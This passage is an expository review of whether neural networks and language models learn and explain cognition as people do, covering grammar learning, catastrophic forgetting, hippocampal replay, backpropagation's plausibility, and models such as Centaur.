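Language models train on the same task as Elman's networks. The main difference in design is attention, which lets a transformer predict "likes" by referring directly to "man", whereas Elman's network had to carry the subject's number forward in its hidden state. Attention also makes the transformer less like a human listener, who cannot keep every word of a long conversation available.

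The amount of text differs even more. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on small collections of text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by early adolescence.

| Learner | Amount of language |
|---|---|
| Elman's 1990 network | 27,354 words, six times over |
| A child by about 13 | Up to about 100 million words |
| BabyLM entries | 10 million or 100 million words, depending on the category |
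| Llama 3, a language model of 2024 | More than 15 trillion word fragments |

Llama 3 therefore learned from roughly a hundred thousand times as much language as a child does. Models like it write grammatical text on almost any subject, which shows that learning to predict text can produce a working command of grammar. But the argument from the poverty of the stimulus has always been about learning from as little language as children get.

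### Are language models theories of language?

The psychologist Steven Piantadosi argues that language models are theories of language, and the best available. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* cites this as an example of how far some cognitive scientists have gone, since linguists had long assumed that language required symbolic models. Part of his case is that a language model makes a definite prediction about every sentence, including its meaning in context, whereas a typical grammatical theory covers selected constructions and leaves learning for later. The model also learns from text without built-in grammatical categories, which Chomsky's approach had led people to think impossible.

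The linguist Roni Katzir replied that such models are poor theories of human language. One objection is that they do not separate what is grammatical from what is likely. People can recognise that a bizarre sentence is grammatical and that a common mistake is not, but a language model assigns only probabilities, and it may give the mistake a higher one. A defender can answer by comparing sentences that differ only in the grammatical point being tested, which cancels out much of the effect of unusual words. But the researcher then supplies the distinction that the theory was supposed to explain.

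Chomsky's own, broader objection starts from the observation that human languages differ a great deal, but certain rules seem never to occur. For example, no known language negates a sentence by adding a word after the third word, whatever the third word is. Chomsky takes this as a sign that children can consider only some kinds of grammar. In a 2023 newspaper essay, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that language models learn possible and impossible languages equally easily. If so, the models' success with English would not help explain why humans have languages like English.

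This argument is good if the models really are so indiscriminate and if the missing languages are missing because children could not learn them. Languages might also lack counting rules because such rules are awkward in conversation, or because no ordinary process of historical change produces them.

### Experiments on impossible languages

In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the first of these conditions. They altered a BabyLM collection of English text and trained a separate copy of GPT-2, a small transformer, on each version. Some versions shuffled the words of every sentence, and others reversed all or part of each sentence. A subtler version put the marker for a singular or plural verb four words after the verb, so the network had to count. The networks generally learned ordinary English, or a closely matched control, more efficiently than the impossible versions. The difference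 was large for shuffled sentences and much smaller for the version that required counting.

Some of these differences would appear in any learner. Randomly shuffling five different words can produce 120 orders, which adds at most log₂ 120, or 6.9 bits, of uncertainty that no learner could remove. Reversal is a fairer test because it preserves all the information in the sentence. If "dogs" begins a sentence with probability 0.1 and "bark" follows it with probability 0.2, the two-word sentence has a probability of 0.02. Read backwards, "bark" might come first with probability 0.05 and "dogs" might follow it with probability 0.4, which also gives 0.02. An ideal predictor does equally well in both directions, so if a network does worse in one, the difference is due to the network. The same holds for any fixed rearrangement that a reader could undo.

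Later studies disagree about how general the effect is. In 2025, Xiulin Yang and colleagues extended the method to 12 languages from four families. GPT-2 mostly learned real languages more easily than their impossible counterparts, but it learned some impossible languages more easily than some real ones. Imry Ziv, Katzir and colleagues tested more languages and more kinds of alteration that year and reported that, in most cases, GPT-2 learned the real and impossible versions equally well. Jeffrey Bowers and Jeff Mitchell reviewed the experiments and concluded that certain impossible languages are hard for networks to learn only because they are more complex or more random.

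So language models do learn some things more easily than others, but their preferences are weak and only partly match the human pattern. GPT-2's preference for relationships between nearby words is probably a real similarity, since human languages also tend to keep related words close together. But this preference probably does not explain why human languages lack counting rules, since the networks handled counting well.

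There is little evidence from people. In a 2003 brain-imaging study, Mariacristina Musso, Andrea Moro and colleagues taught German speakers real rules of Italian and Japanese along with invented rules based on word position. Participants learned both kinds of rule, but activity in Broca's area, a region important for language, rose with proficiency only for the real ones. Calling a rule "impossible" may therefore mean that people learn it as a puzzle rather than as language. Experiments that measure only how well a network predicts cannot detect that difference.

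### Learning from as much as a child hears

Training on smaller collections of text addresses the poverty of the stimulus more directly. The best BabyLM entry of 2023 learned from 100 million words and did about as well as Llama 2, which had learned from about two trillion word fragments, at choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair. It went over its text many times, which a child cannot do with speech, and much of that text was originally written rather than spoken. But a model evidently does not need the enormous quantities of text used for commercial models to learn most of the grammar in such tests. Much of the additional text presumably teaches facts, styles and other skills.

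Chomsky's question rule has proved harder to learn. In 2023, Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained recurrent networks and transformers on transcripts of speech to children. Both predicted the text well, but on questions they behaved more as if they had learned to move the first auxiliary than the main one. Children avoid this mistake. The result supports Legate and Yang's view that such speech contains too little evidence of the rule, at least for these learners. Children also have the surroundings, tone of voice and some idea of what the speaker wants to know, which the transcripts lacked.

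Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald removed a rare construction, phrases like "a beautiful five days", from a collection of text roughly the size of what a child hears, then trained transformers on the rest. The networks still preferred such phrases to scrambled versions of them, apparently by generalising from related phrases such as "a few days". The experiment tests the second step of the argument, which critics had mostly left alone, and suggests that learning a rule may not require the sentences that seem essential to it.

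McCoy and Griffiths (2025) instead prepared a network before training it on English. They generated thousands of artificial languages from a Bayesian model that favours simple grammars, and adjusted the network's starting weights until it could learn such languages from few examples. They describe this as distilling the Bayesian model's preferences into the network. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* reports that this preparation helped the network somewhat in handling deeper levels of structure.

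Goodale and colleagues (2025) accept that the method helps but dispute the explanation. In their experiments, training on a single artificial language could help as much as training on 5,000, if that language required a useful mechanism such as a counter. They conclude that the network acquires such mechanisms rather than a general preference for simple grammars. A network's starting weights correspond to what a child is born with, so McCoy and Griffiths's network does not support the blank-slate view. But if the useful part of those starting weights is a counter, it could serve many purposes besides language, and a nativist would have to show that children need something more specific.

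Futrell and Mahowald (2025) treat language models as working examples of how language can be learned gradually from experience. Linguists can take the models apart and retrain them, but Futrell and Mahowald still rely on linguistic theory to describe what the models have learned. They reject both the view that the models have made linguistics obsolete and the view that linguists can learn nothing from them. This is the most defensible current position because it claims no more about the models than the experiments support. It leaves Chomsky's question open, since children may not learn grammar the way the models do.

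### Evidence that would decide

A decisive experiment would combine several of these methods. Researchers would record everything that several children hear and see, remove every question of the type that distinguishes Chomsky's two rules, and train networks of several designs on the rest. They would test meaning as well as word order, for example by checking whether "Can eagles that fly eat?" produces an answer about eating. If networks with no special preparation for language reliably learned the structure-dependent rule, this instance of the argument would fail. If they all learned the wrong rule while children of the same age used the right one, children must bring something that the networks lack. Researchers could then add candidate biases to the starting weights one at a time and check whether the one that worked also helped with music, planning or other tasks with nested structure.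 Chomsky has predicted a bias that helps only with language.

Impossible languages also need to be tested on people. Children and networks would learn small invented languages that carry equal amounts of information and differ only in whether their rules depend on structure or on counting. If the networks learned the counting rules as easily as the structural ones, but children failed to learn them or treated them as a puzzle, the networks would be poor theories of how people acquire language, however well they wrote it.

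## Forgetting, slow learning and the brain: do networks learn as people do?

Children and networks differ in the order in which they meet material as well as the amount. A language model's training text is mixed together, but people usually study one subject after another, and someone who learns Spanish after French keeps most of the French. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found that a typical connectionist network could not retain earlier learning in this way, even with simple sums.

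### Forgetting the ones

McCloskey and Cohen's network had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. Each digit turned on three neighbouring units, and a few more inputs showed which operation to perform. They used backpropagation to teach the network the 17 sums that contain a 1, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, until it made no mistakes. They then taught it the 17 sums that contain a 2, and kept testing it on the ones. Its score on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one pass through the twos, and to 30% after another. French (1999) reports in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* that the score fell to 1% within about ten passes and to zero within 15.

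McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference. To compare it with human forgetting, they simulated a 1959 experiment by Jean Barnes and Benton Underwood. People in that experiment learned to answer nonsense syllables such as "dax" with adjectives such as "regal", then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Those who had mastered the new list still recalled more than half of the old one. The network lost nearly all of the old list before it gave any correct answers from the new one, even though extra input units showed which list applied. Changing the number of hidden units, the learning rate or the amount of practice on the old list did not solve the problem.

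A single output unit is enough to show the cause. In McCloskey and Cohen's code, the digits 1 and 2 share two of their three units. Call the four units involved a, b, c and d, so that 1 turns on a, b and c, while 2 turns on b, c and d. Suppose that a linear output unit should give 1 for the digit 1 and −1 for the digit 2. With all weights starting at zero, the delta rule leads to these results:

| Training | Weights from a, b, c, d | Output for 1 | Output for 2 |
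|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1, until correct | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Then only 2, until correct | 0.33, −0.22, −0.22, −0.56 | −0.11 | −1 |
| 1 and 2 in alternation from the start | 1, 0, 0, −1 | 1 | −1 |

Training on 2 has to bring the output down from 0.67 to −1, and it does this by lowering all three active weights equally. The response to 1 depends on two of those weights, so it changes too. The last row shows that one set of weights can handle both digits. Alternating training reaches those weights because any change to b or c that helps one digit hurts the other and the next trial reverses it, so only the changes to a and d last.

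French describes several early remedies that reduced the overlap between items, for example by letting only a few hidden units respond to each one. These networks forgot less but were worse at generalising, because generalising depends on that overlap.

### Were the lessons realistic?

Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, repeated the experiment and saw the same forgetting, but argued that much of the seemingly lost knowledge was still in the weights. After 40 passes through the twos, their network answered only 12.5% of the ones correctly. Three passes through a mixture of ones and threes raised this to 86%, and five raised it to 97.5%. The network relearned the ones faster than it learned the threes, which were new.

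Schools don't stop teaching sums involving one before they start on sums involving two, so Hetherington and Seidenberg introduced new sums gradually while phasing out the old. Thirty-five passes after its last practice with sums involving one, the network still got 91% of them right. This overlap removes much of the problem for school arithmetic, but not for experiments like Barnes and Underwood's, in which people study one list and then another. French adds that some networks later proved to have lost old material more deeply, so that brief retraining did not restore it.

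Animals may sometimes forget as the networks did. French describes rats that learned to expect food 40 seconds after the start of a trial, then 8 seconds, then 40 again. Switching back to 40 took them no less time than the original switch to 8, as if they had retained nothing from the first training. Rats that had learned both intervals together could switch quickly between them.

### A fast store and a slow learner

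In 1995 McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly treated the failure as a clue to how the brain organises memory. Their theory of complementary learning systems divides learning between the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe. The neocortex learns like a connectionist network, by slightly changing many weights that different memories share. The hippocampus stores each experience quickly, in a pattern with few active neurons, so that the patterns for even similar experiences hardly overlap. During later recall, rest or sleep, it replays the experience to the neocortex, where it mixes with older material. Each replay changes the neocortex's weights a little more.

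Evidence for two systems came from amnesia. Surgeons removed most of the hippocampus and some nearby tissue from both sides of the brain of a patient known as HM. Afterwards he could hardly form new memories of facts or events, but he kept much of his older knowledge and could gradually learn skills, such as tracing a figure seen in a mirror.

Damage to the hippocampus also tends to erase recent memories more than old ones. In 1992 Jeansok Kim and Michael Fanselow gave rats 15 pairings of a tone with a shock, then damaged the hippocampus after 1, 7, 14 or 28 days. Rats that had surgery after one day showed hardly any fear when returned to the place where they had received the shocks. The longer the delay before surgery, the more fear the rats showed. This counts against the idea that the brain makes two copies of a memory at the start and both simply fade, because the surviving copy would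 be weaker after a longer delay.

To simulate these results, the 1995 theorists trained a network on 20 random pairings, showing it each one once per simulated day. They then added a new pairing, which they assumed the hippocampus would replay. The network's memory for the new pairing grew at a rate that matched the rats' results within the margin of error. The fit is modest evidence, since they had chosen the learning rate to produce it and had not simulated the hippocampus.

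The advantage of mixing old and new material was clearer when they returned to Rumelhart's semantic network. Once it had learned about plants and animals, they taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but not fly. Trained on the penguin alone, the network learned quickly but began to produce the penguin's abilities for other animals and, to some extent, for plants. Mixing the penguin with the old material slowed learning but did almost no damage to what the network had already learned.

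Slow learning also helps a network find general patterns. Suppose that a weight estimates how often two things occur together by moving a fraction ε (epsilon) of the way towards each new observation. An observation made k steps earlier then contributes

ε(1 − ε)ᵏ

of the estimate. If ε is 0.5, the latest observation supplies half of the estimate by itself. If ε is 0.01, the last 100 observations together supply about 63%, so accidental features of any one of them largely average out. No single learning rate is good both for remembering yesterday's lunch and for learning what lunches are usually like.

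The theory requires the hippocampus to replay experiences, and by 1994 Matthew Wilson and McNaughton had evidence that it does. They recorded 50 to 100 neurons at a time in rats and found that neurons active together while the rats explored tended to be active together again during later sleep. This showed replay in the hippocampus, but not that the neocortex was learning from it.

### Learning quickly what fits

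The theory originally suggested that the neocortex always takes in new facts slowly. *Integration of new information in memory* (McClelland, McNaughton and Lampinen, 2020) discusses an exception that Dorothy Tse and colleagues found in 2007. Rats spent several weeks learning where in an arena to dig for each of six flavours of food. A single session then introduced two new flavours, in places next to familiar ones. Two days later, the researchers operated on some of the rats to destroy the hippocampus. These rats remembered the new places as well as the others did, but could not learn any further pairs of flavour and place. In an unfamiliar arena, even healthy rats learned slowly again.

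The rats apparently needed the hippocampus to learn the new places, but within two days the neocortex held the memories, because the places fitted a layout it already represented. Rumelhart's network behaves similarly. It can quickly learn about a new bird with the same properties as a robin, but not about a penguin, which combines a bird's name with a fish's abilities.

McClelland and colleagues explained the difference using linear networks like those that Saxe had analysed. They divided what a network must learn about a new item into parts that fit distinctions it already makes, such as animals versus plants, and parts that require a new distinction. It can learn the first kind quickly without replay, because the weights that carry those distinctions are already large. The weights for a new distinction start near zero, so the network learns it slowly and needs practice mixed with old material.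 That practice can concentrate on similar items, so a learner adding an unusual bird may need to revisit other birds, but not every tree and flower.

*Complementary Learning Systems Theory Updated* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) had already revised the theory to allow fast learning in the neocortex when new material fits what it has learned. Another part of the original account is still disputed. Lynn Nadel and Morris Moscovitch argued in 1997 that detailed memories of particular events depend on the hippocampus however old they are. If so, replay builds general knowledge from these memories but does not move them out of the hippocampus.

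### Replay and forgetting in deep networks

Engineers met the same problem when they trained deep networks to play video games. Successive moments in a game are very similar, so a network that learns only from the current moment can lose what it learned in other situations. In Neuroscience News' *How Insights into Human Learning Can Foster Smarter Artificial Intelligence*, Kumaran says that the DeepMind networks that successfully played Space Invaders and Breakout had "a memory buffer akin to the hippocampus". The buffer stored recent episodes of play and mixed them into later training. Other methods avoid storing old examples by training a network to generate imitations of them.

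Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses no replay. It makes important weights harder to change by adding a penalty to the error on the new task:

E = E_new + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of a weight after the old task, Fᵢ estimates how much the old answers depend on it, and λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. In the example with the two digits, the response to 1 depends on a, b and c but not on d. With a strong enough penalty, training therefore keeps the first three weights near 0.33 and moves d to about −1.67, which gives the right output for both digits. The method becomes less useful as tasks accumulate, because fewer weights remain free to change.

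These methods reduced the problem but did not remove it. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), deep networks still "almost completely lack" people's ability to keep learning new things.

Language models also forget when developers train them further on a narrow task. In 2023 Suhas Kotha and colleagues found that translating the prompt into another language restored some of the lost abilities. The further training had evidently done more to change when the model used those abilities than to erase them, which resembles Hetherington and Seidenberg's finding with sums. Including old text in the further training also helps. Adam Ibrahim and colleagues reported in 2024 that models could learn from large amounts of new text about as well as if they had been retrained from scratch on all the text, old and new, provided that developers mixed in some old text and adjusted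 the learning rate suitably. When the old and new text were similar, 5% old text was enough.

How much a network forgets also depends on how it is trained. In 2025 Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal compared models that learned a new task from correct answers with models that learned it by reinforcement, which rewards a model for good answers of its own. Both kinds did about equally well on the new task, but the models trained by reinforcement forgot less. Models forgot more the further their answers on the new task moved from their original ones. Reinforcement starts from answers the model already produces, so it tends to settle on a solution close to them.

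### A second way to learn

Language models can also learn faster through in-context learning, which does not change their weights. If a prompt explains that a "blicket" is a left-handed teapot, the model can use the word correctly without damaging its other knowledge. Like learning in the hippocampus, this is fast, needs only one example and keeps separate items apart, in this case through attention. But the learning lasts only as long as the explanation remains in the input. Unless developers add some form of storage, the model starts the next conversation as HM might have done, with its general knowledge intact but no memory of the last one.

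In-context learning may also explain one way people differ from ordinary networks. In 2018 Timo Flesch and colleagues taught people to sort pictures of trees by how leafy they were in one setting and by how many branches they had in another. People who practised the rules in blocks, one rule at a time, did better on a later mixed test than people who practised both together. Networks trained in the usual way did worse with blocks, because learning the second rule destroyed the first. But when the network described earlier that combined colours with animals learned in context, it did better with blocks, as people do.

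In 2025, Lampinen, McClelland and colleagues examined what a network would gain from a lasting store of individual experiences. A language model trained on the sentence that one person is another's mother often fails when asked who the mother's child is, but it answers easily if the same sentence is in its input. Training adjusts the weights for the question practised, whereas a stored sentence can be used to answer other questions too. Adding a store of past examples improved the network's performance on several problems of this kind, though the researchers had arranged for the store always to return a relevant example. The results show why a brain would benefit from keeping separate memories, but they don't explain how it finds the right one.

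### Could a brain use backpropagation?

In the theory of complementary systems, the neocortex learns gradually from its errors, but it seems unlikely to do so by backpropagation. Backpropagation sends error signals back through the same weights that carry activity forward, but connections between neurons carry signals in one direction. A brain would need return paths with matching strengths, and some way to keep error signals apart from ordinary activity. Neuroscientists, notably Francis Crick in 1989, saw no sign of such machinery.

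One reply relies on the two-way connections that cortical areas generally have. In 1988 Hinton and McClelland showed that a hidden unit can derive an error signal from ordinary activity by comparing the feedback it receives before and after the correct output appears. Suppose an output unit has an activation of 0.3 and a target of 1, and its return connection to the hidden unit has a weight of 0.5. The feedback is 0.15 at first and 0.5 once the correct output appears. The difference of 0.35 is the error of 0.7 times the weight, which is what backpropagation would send, apart from the slope of the activation function. The return weights should resemble the forward ones but need not match them exactly, and some learning rules bring the two closer over time.

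Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues went further in 2016, sending the errors back through fixed random weights. Their networks still learned, because the forward weights gradually came into rough agreement with the random ones. A small change to the weights reduces the error whenever its direction is less than 90 degrees from that of gradient descent, so a crude signal can be enough. But in 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that this method and several related ones did far worse than backpropagation at recognising objects in a large collection of photographs.

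A brain might also do better than backpropagation in some respects. Yuhang Song, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues proposed in 2024 that neurons first settle into the activity that would give the right output, and that the connections then change to make this activity more likely. In their simulations, learning in this order interfered less with earlier learning than backpropagation did. Nobody has shown that the neocortex learns by any of these methods, but they refute the claim that no plausible brain could compute useful error signals for hidden units. The 1995 theory requires only that some such method exists and works slowly.

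### Learning without a teacher

In September 2025, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, raised a version of the objection that learners rarely have a teacher to supply targets. He said on a podcast that supervised learning, which means training on inputs labelled with correct answers, "is not something that happens in nature". He pointed out that squirrels learn about the world without going to school.

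The philosopher Daniel Rothschild replies in *The New Associationism* that learners can construct their own labels even if nature supplies none. An image generator, for instance, learns to identify random noise that a program has added to a picture, so the correct answer is available without a human teacher. Prediction can also provide labels for animals, as it did for Elman's networks.

Rewards that come late need more work. A program learning chess finds out only at the end whether it has won. Temporal-difference learning, a method Sutton helped to develop, gives it something to correct after every move:

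δ = r + V(next) − V(now)

V is the program's estimate of how much reward will follow from a position, and r is any reward it has just received. If it values one position at 0.7 and the next at 0.4, with no reward yet, the error is −0.3, and the program lowers its estimate for the earlier position. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that the firing of dopamine neurons follows a similar pattern, increasing after unexpected rewards and dropping when an expected reward does not arrive. This finding, which comes from Sutton's field, is some of the best evidence that brains make their own targets.

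Sutton's objection still partly applies to language models. Squirrels and language models both learn from prediction errors. But a squirrel predicts what will happen to it, which depends partly on what it does, so it can test its beliefs by acting on them. A language model can't do this in its main phase of training, because it predicts text that people have already written.

Rothschild's modest associationism, with its single gradual learning process, closely resembles Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner's 1972 theory of how animals learn that one event signals another. Their equation is almost the same as the delta rule. Rothschild does not claim that association explains everything. Attention and convolution go beyond what the old associationists imagined, and a trained network may do something more like reasoning than conditioning. A shared learning rule is also compatible with innate biases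 about number or space.

The evidence on forgetting also limits how far the success of deep networks supports associationism. HM could still learn gradually, but that did not let him remember a conversation, which most people can do after hearing it once. Deep networks show how much gradual error correction can achieve when training examples are plentiful and mixed together, so their success supports an associationist account of the slow system. The hippocampus also forms associations, but it can form them from a single episode and keeps them separate. An associationist could reply that both systems follow one rule at different speeds. In 2022, O'Reilly and colleagues gave this reply some support with a model of the hippocampus that used error correction throughout. It learned faster and stored more than their earlier version. If the real hippocampus works this way, the old doctrine was right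 that one kind of learning serves many purposes, but wrong that it has to be gradual.

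## When does a network that fits behaviour explain it?

O'Reilly and colleagues' model shows that a hippocampus could learn by correcting errors, but not that a real one does. Similarly, any successful network may produce human-like answers by a different process from the one people use. Psychologists were already debating this problem when networks had a few hundred units. It is more urgent for deep networks, which often predict behaviour better than psychological theories do and are far harder to understand.

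### A network as an object of study

In *Networks and Theories* (1991), Michael McCloskey argued that a connectionist network is neither a theory nor a simulation of one, though it may help researchers develop theories. His main example was Seidenberg and McClelland's 1989 network for reading aloud. Its designers could specify every unit, training word and learning step, but they did not know exactly what the network had learned about English spelling. They also did not know which of its features were essential and which were only convenient, and a theory of reading has to identify the essential ones.

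McCloskey suggested using networks as psychologists use laboratory animals. Researchers can do experiments on a rat that they could not do on a person, and then generalise the results. Networks are even more convenient because researchers know their exact structure. Green (2001), in *Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science*, objects that similar bodies and a shared evolutionary history justify generalising from rats to people, but nothing comparable justifies generalising from networks. Green also argues that running a network is only a mathematical derivation, so its result could not have been otherwise. This objection is weaker, since people can learn a great deal from consequences they had not foreseen, such as the letter model's prediction about SPCT.

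Green gives the example of a historian who trains a network on the conditions before many past uprisings until it produces the right outcome for each. The hidden units correspond to nothing in history or political science, so the historian can predict revolutions but has no theory of why they happen. Green had the same difficulty with his own network, LOGINET2. It learned 80% of the standard transformations of propositional logic and then performed the other 20% correctly, but he could not describe its hidden units in logical terms.

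In *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?* (1998), Green objected that connectionist models contain hundreds of theoretical terms, one for each unit and connection, and that many of their features are optional. He recommended that connectionists use only principles known to hold for neurons. In *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing* (1998), Goldsmith replied that theories come from scientists, who use networks to develop and test their ideas. Goldsmith argued that the theoretical terms are properties of the whole network, such as the stable patterns it settles into, and that a psychologist can study these without claiming that each unit is a neuron.

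### Seidenberg's answer, tested on reading

Seidenberg replied to critics of this kind in *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory* (1993). A descriptive theory summarises experimental results and predicts new ones. An explanatory theory must "appeal to a small set of concepts that are independently motivated" (quoted by Goldsmith). A network therefore explains a result if the result follows from general connectionist principles together with facts about the domain, such as the spelling of English.

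The 1989 reading network passes this test for its best-known result, that irregularity slows people on rare words but hardly at all on common ones. In 1996 Plaut and colleagues derived the pattern for a simplified network without hidden units. The activation of a correct sound unit is

a = F(f + friends − enemies)

where F is the sigmoid, f is the frequency of the word, and the other two terms are the total frequencies of its friends and enemies, weighted by similarity. Those two terms matter less for a common word, because its activation is already near the sigmoid's ceiling.

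The equation follows from shared weights and a sigmoid, which connectionists had adopted for other reasons, and nothing in it is specific to reading. It links two effects that psychologists had usually explained separately.

McCloskey's criticism fits the network's poor reading of invented words much better. The network's designers and Coltheart disagreed about the cause, and nobody could settle this by inspecting the weights. The strongest evidence came from building another network with a different code for spelling. Bullinaria's networks also learned to read by adjusting shared weights, but word frequency hardly affected them, so the general principles do not guarantee even the best-known result without suitable training conditions.

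One way to find a network's essential features is to vary everything else. Goldsmith cites Plaut and Shallice's work on deep dyslexia, in which they varied the task definition, network layout, training procedure and scoring method. The mixture of visual and semantic errors after the network was damaged hardly changed. All the versions had learned to settle into stable patterns for word meanings. This is a good answer to Green's complaint about optional features, although it shows only which features matter in the networks.

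### Deep networks as models of vision

The same dispute returned when deep networks began to recognise photographs. By 2017, 29 of the 38 teams in an annual competition to sort photographs into 1,000 categories had exceeded 95% accuracy. Many neuroscientists now consider these networks the best available models of how people and monkeys recognise objects, because the networks also predict brain activity and patterns of error better than other models do.

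Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, argue that these predictions are weak evidence. Their main example is Brain-Score, a benchmark that rates networks by how well they predict data from several studies. In one study, researchers recorded neurons in two macaques looking at thousands of pictures, and systematically varied the size, position and orientation of the objects. Another study used 17 kinds of altered image, including line drawings. Brain-Score averages over the variation within each study, so a high score does not reveal which features of the pictures a network used.

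Researchers often compare two systems by measuring how differently each responds to every pair of pictures, then correlating the two sets of differences. Suppose one system responds only to shape and the other only to colour. If the pictures are two pink faces and two grey cars, both systems give a difference of 0 within each category and 1 between categories, so the correlation is 1. If the pictures are a pink face, a grey face, a pink car and a grey car, the correlation for the same two systems is −0.5.

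Marin Dujmović, Bowers and others produced a similar confusion in real networks. They added a small patch to each training photograph, and the patch's position indicated the category, so the networks could classify the photograph without using the object. With some arrangements of the patches, these networks matched recordings from monkeys about as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs.

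Bowers and colleagues prefer to test networks with controlled experiments that change one property of the images at a time, and they report that networks account for almost none of the findings psychologists have obtained this way. In a well-known 2019 experiment, Robert Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. When people named one of the two objects, they chose the shape about 96% of the time, compared with 22% for a standard network. This difference would be easy to miss in results averaged over ordinary photographs, where cats have both the shape and the fur of cats.

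Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*, reply that such failures refute particular networks, not the whole approach. Networks perform visual tasks, which most psychological theories cannot do, and they make predictions for any image, so researchers can test them on natural photographs as well as in designed experiments. Each failure then helps researchers improve the next model. For example, when Geirhos's group retrained the network on pictures with randomly altered surfaces, it chose the shape 81% of the time, so the preference for surfaces came largely from the training pictures.

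This is a sound defence of building networks, but it also limits what a success can show. If a failure counts only against one network trained in one way, then a high benchmark score supports only that trained network. It does not support "deep networks" as a theory of vision, just as a correct equation does not support algebra as a theory of physics.

Yovel and Abudarham (2023), in *Why psychologists should embrace rather than abandon DNNs*, stress a different benefit. Deep networks generate complex, high-level representations that older, handcrafted models lacked, and psychologists can study these to learn about the nature and origin of human vision. For instance, a researcher can change what a network sees during training and find out which representations depend on which experience. Bowers and colleagues have little reason to object to this, since they want modellers to use networks to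 explain experiments. They object to using a prediction score as a measure of similarity to the brain.

### Centaur

In 2025 Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues extended the predictive approach from vision to much of experimental psychology. They wrote out 160 experiments as text, with over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, on topics such as memory, gambling and learning from reward. They built a model called Centaur by training Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion weights, to predict each choice from the instructions and the participant's earlier choices. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only a small set of added ones.

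They tested Centaur on people whose data it had not seen, and scored each model by the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the choice the person actually made. Lower is better:

| Model | Average score | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Specialised psychological models | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama without the extra training | 0.58 | 56% |

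Centaur beat the specialised models in nearly every experiment. It also predicted choices well in experiments with a changed cover story or structure, and in a type of reasoning task missing from its training. No earlier psychological model had covered such a range.

Critics doubted that Centaur had captured how people think. Bowers and colleagues found that, in a test of short-term memory, it could repeat 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions in some tasks with a command to pick a particular option, and Centaur often still predicted what people had chosen under the original instructions. This suggests that it relied partly on statistical clues in the data rather than on an understanding of the task.

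Sabrina Namazova and colleagues raised a subtler problem: Centaur predicts each choice from input that includes the person's real earlier choices. Suppose people repeat their last choice 80% of the time. A model that always expects repetition with probability 0.8 scores 0.50 (lower is better), well ahead of the 0.69 for guessing between two options, but it doesn't explain why people repeat themselves. In a stricter test, where the model makes all the choices itself, Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur's behaviour differed systematically from people's.

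Binz and colleagues also used Centaur more modestly, to find what a theory had missed. In one experiment, people chose between two products on the basis of several expert ratings. The researchers proposed a simple strategy, looked for choices that Centaur predicted and the strategy did not, and revised the strategy to cover them. The final version predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur and was short enough to understand. The strategy is the explanation here, and Centaur was used to show how much of the behaviour was predictable. Most of the criticisms do not apply to this use, because it does not require Centaur to work like a person.

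### A network that starts from a theory

Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, first train a transformer on artificial data from a Bayesian model until it gives nearly the same answers as that model. This gives the network the Bayesian model's assumptions. They then train it further on people's answers, which lets it depart from those assumptions where people do, and stop when its predictions for new data no longer improve.

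One of their tasks is Joshua Tenenbaum's number game. People see a few numbers between 1 and 100 that a hidden program has produced, and judge which others it is likely to produce. The Bayesian model includes 5,084 hypotheses, such as "even numbers" or "numbers from 50 to 60". In the model, the program picks at random from the numbers its rule allows, so a hypothesis that allows n numbers gives each example a probability of 1/n. "Multiples of 6" allows 16 numbers and "even numbers" allows 50, so the examples 66 and 78 are (50/16)², or almost 10, times as probable under "multiples of 6".

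The Bayesian model gives "multiples of 6" a probability of 0.53, but people mostly miss that rule or find it less convincing. After training on people's answers, the hybrid network also discounted the rule, and its predictions depended much more on whether numbers were odd or even and on their final digits.

The table shows how well each model predicted people on four tasks. The figures are total log probabilities, so those closer to zero are better, and they are comparable only within a row:

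| Task | Bayesian model | Network trained only on artificial data | Network trained only on people | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number game | −31,333 | −31,436 | −31,465 | −28,158 |
| Complex logical concepts | −79,023 | −77,250 | −106,926 | −69,424 |
| Simple logical concepts | −5,554 | −5,601 | −5,925 | −5,261 |
| Lake and Baroni's invented instructions | not reported | −466 | −1,654 | −344 |

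The hybrid performed best every time, and the network trained only on people's answers performed worst, so both stages helped. Lake and colleagues then asked which assumption of the number-game model was wrong. Letting the model learn a new prior probability for every hypothesis barely improved its correlation with people's answers, from 0.66 to 0.67. Letting it also learn how likely each hypothesis was to produce each number raised the correlation to 0.78, close to the hybrid's 0.81. This suggests that the model was wrong mainly about how the program picks its numbers, and less about which rules people find plausible beforehand.

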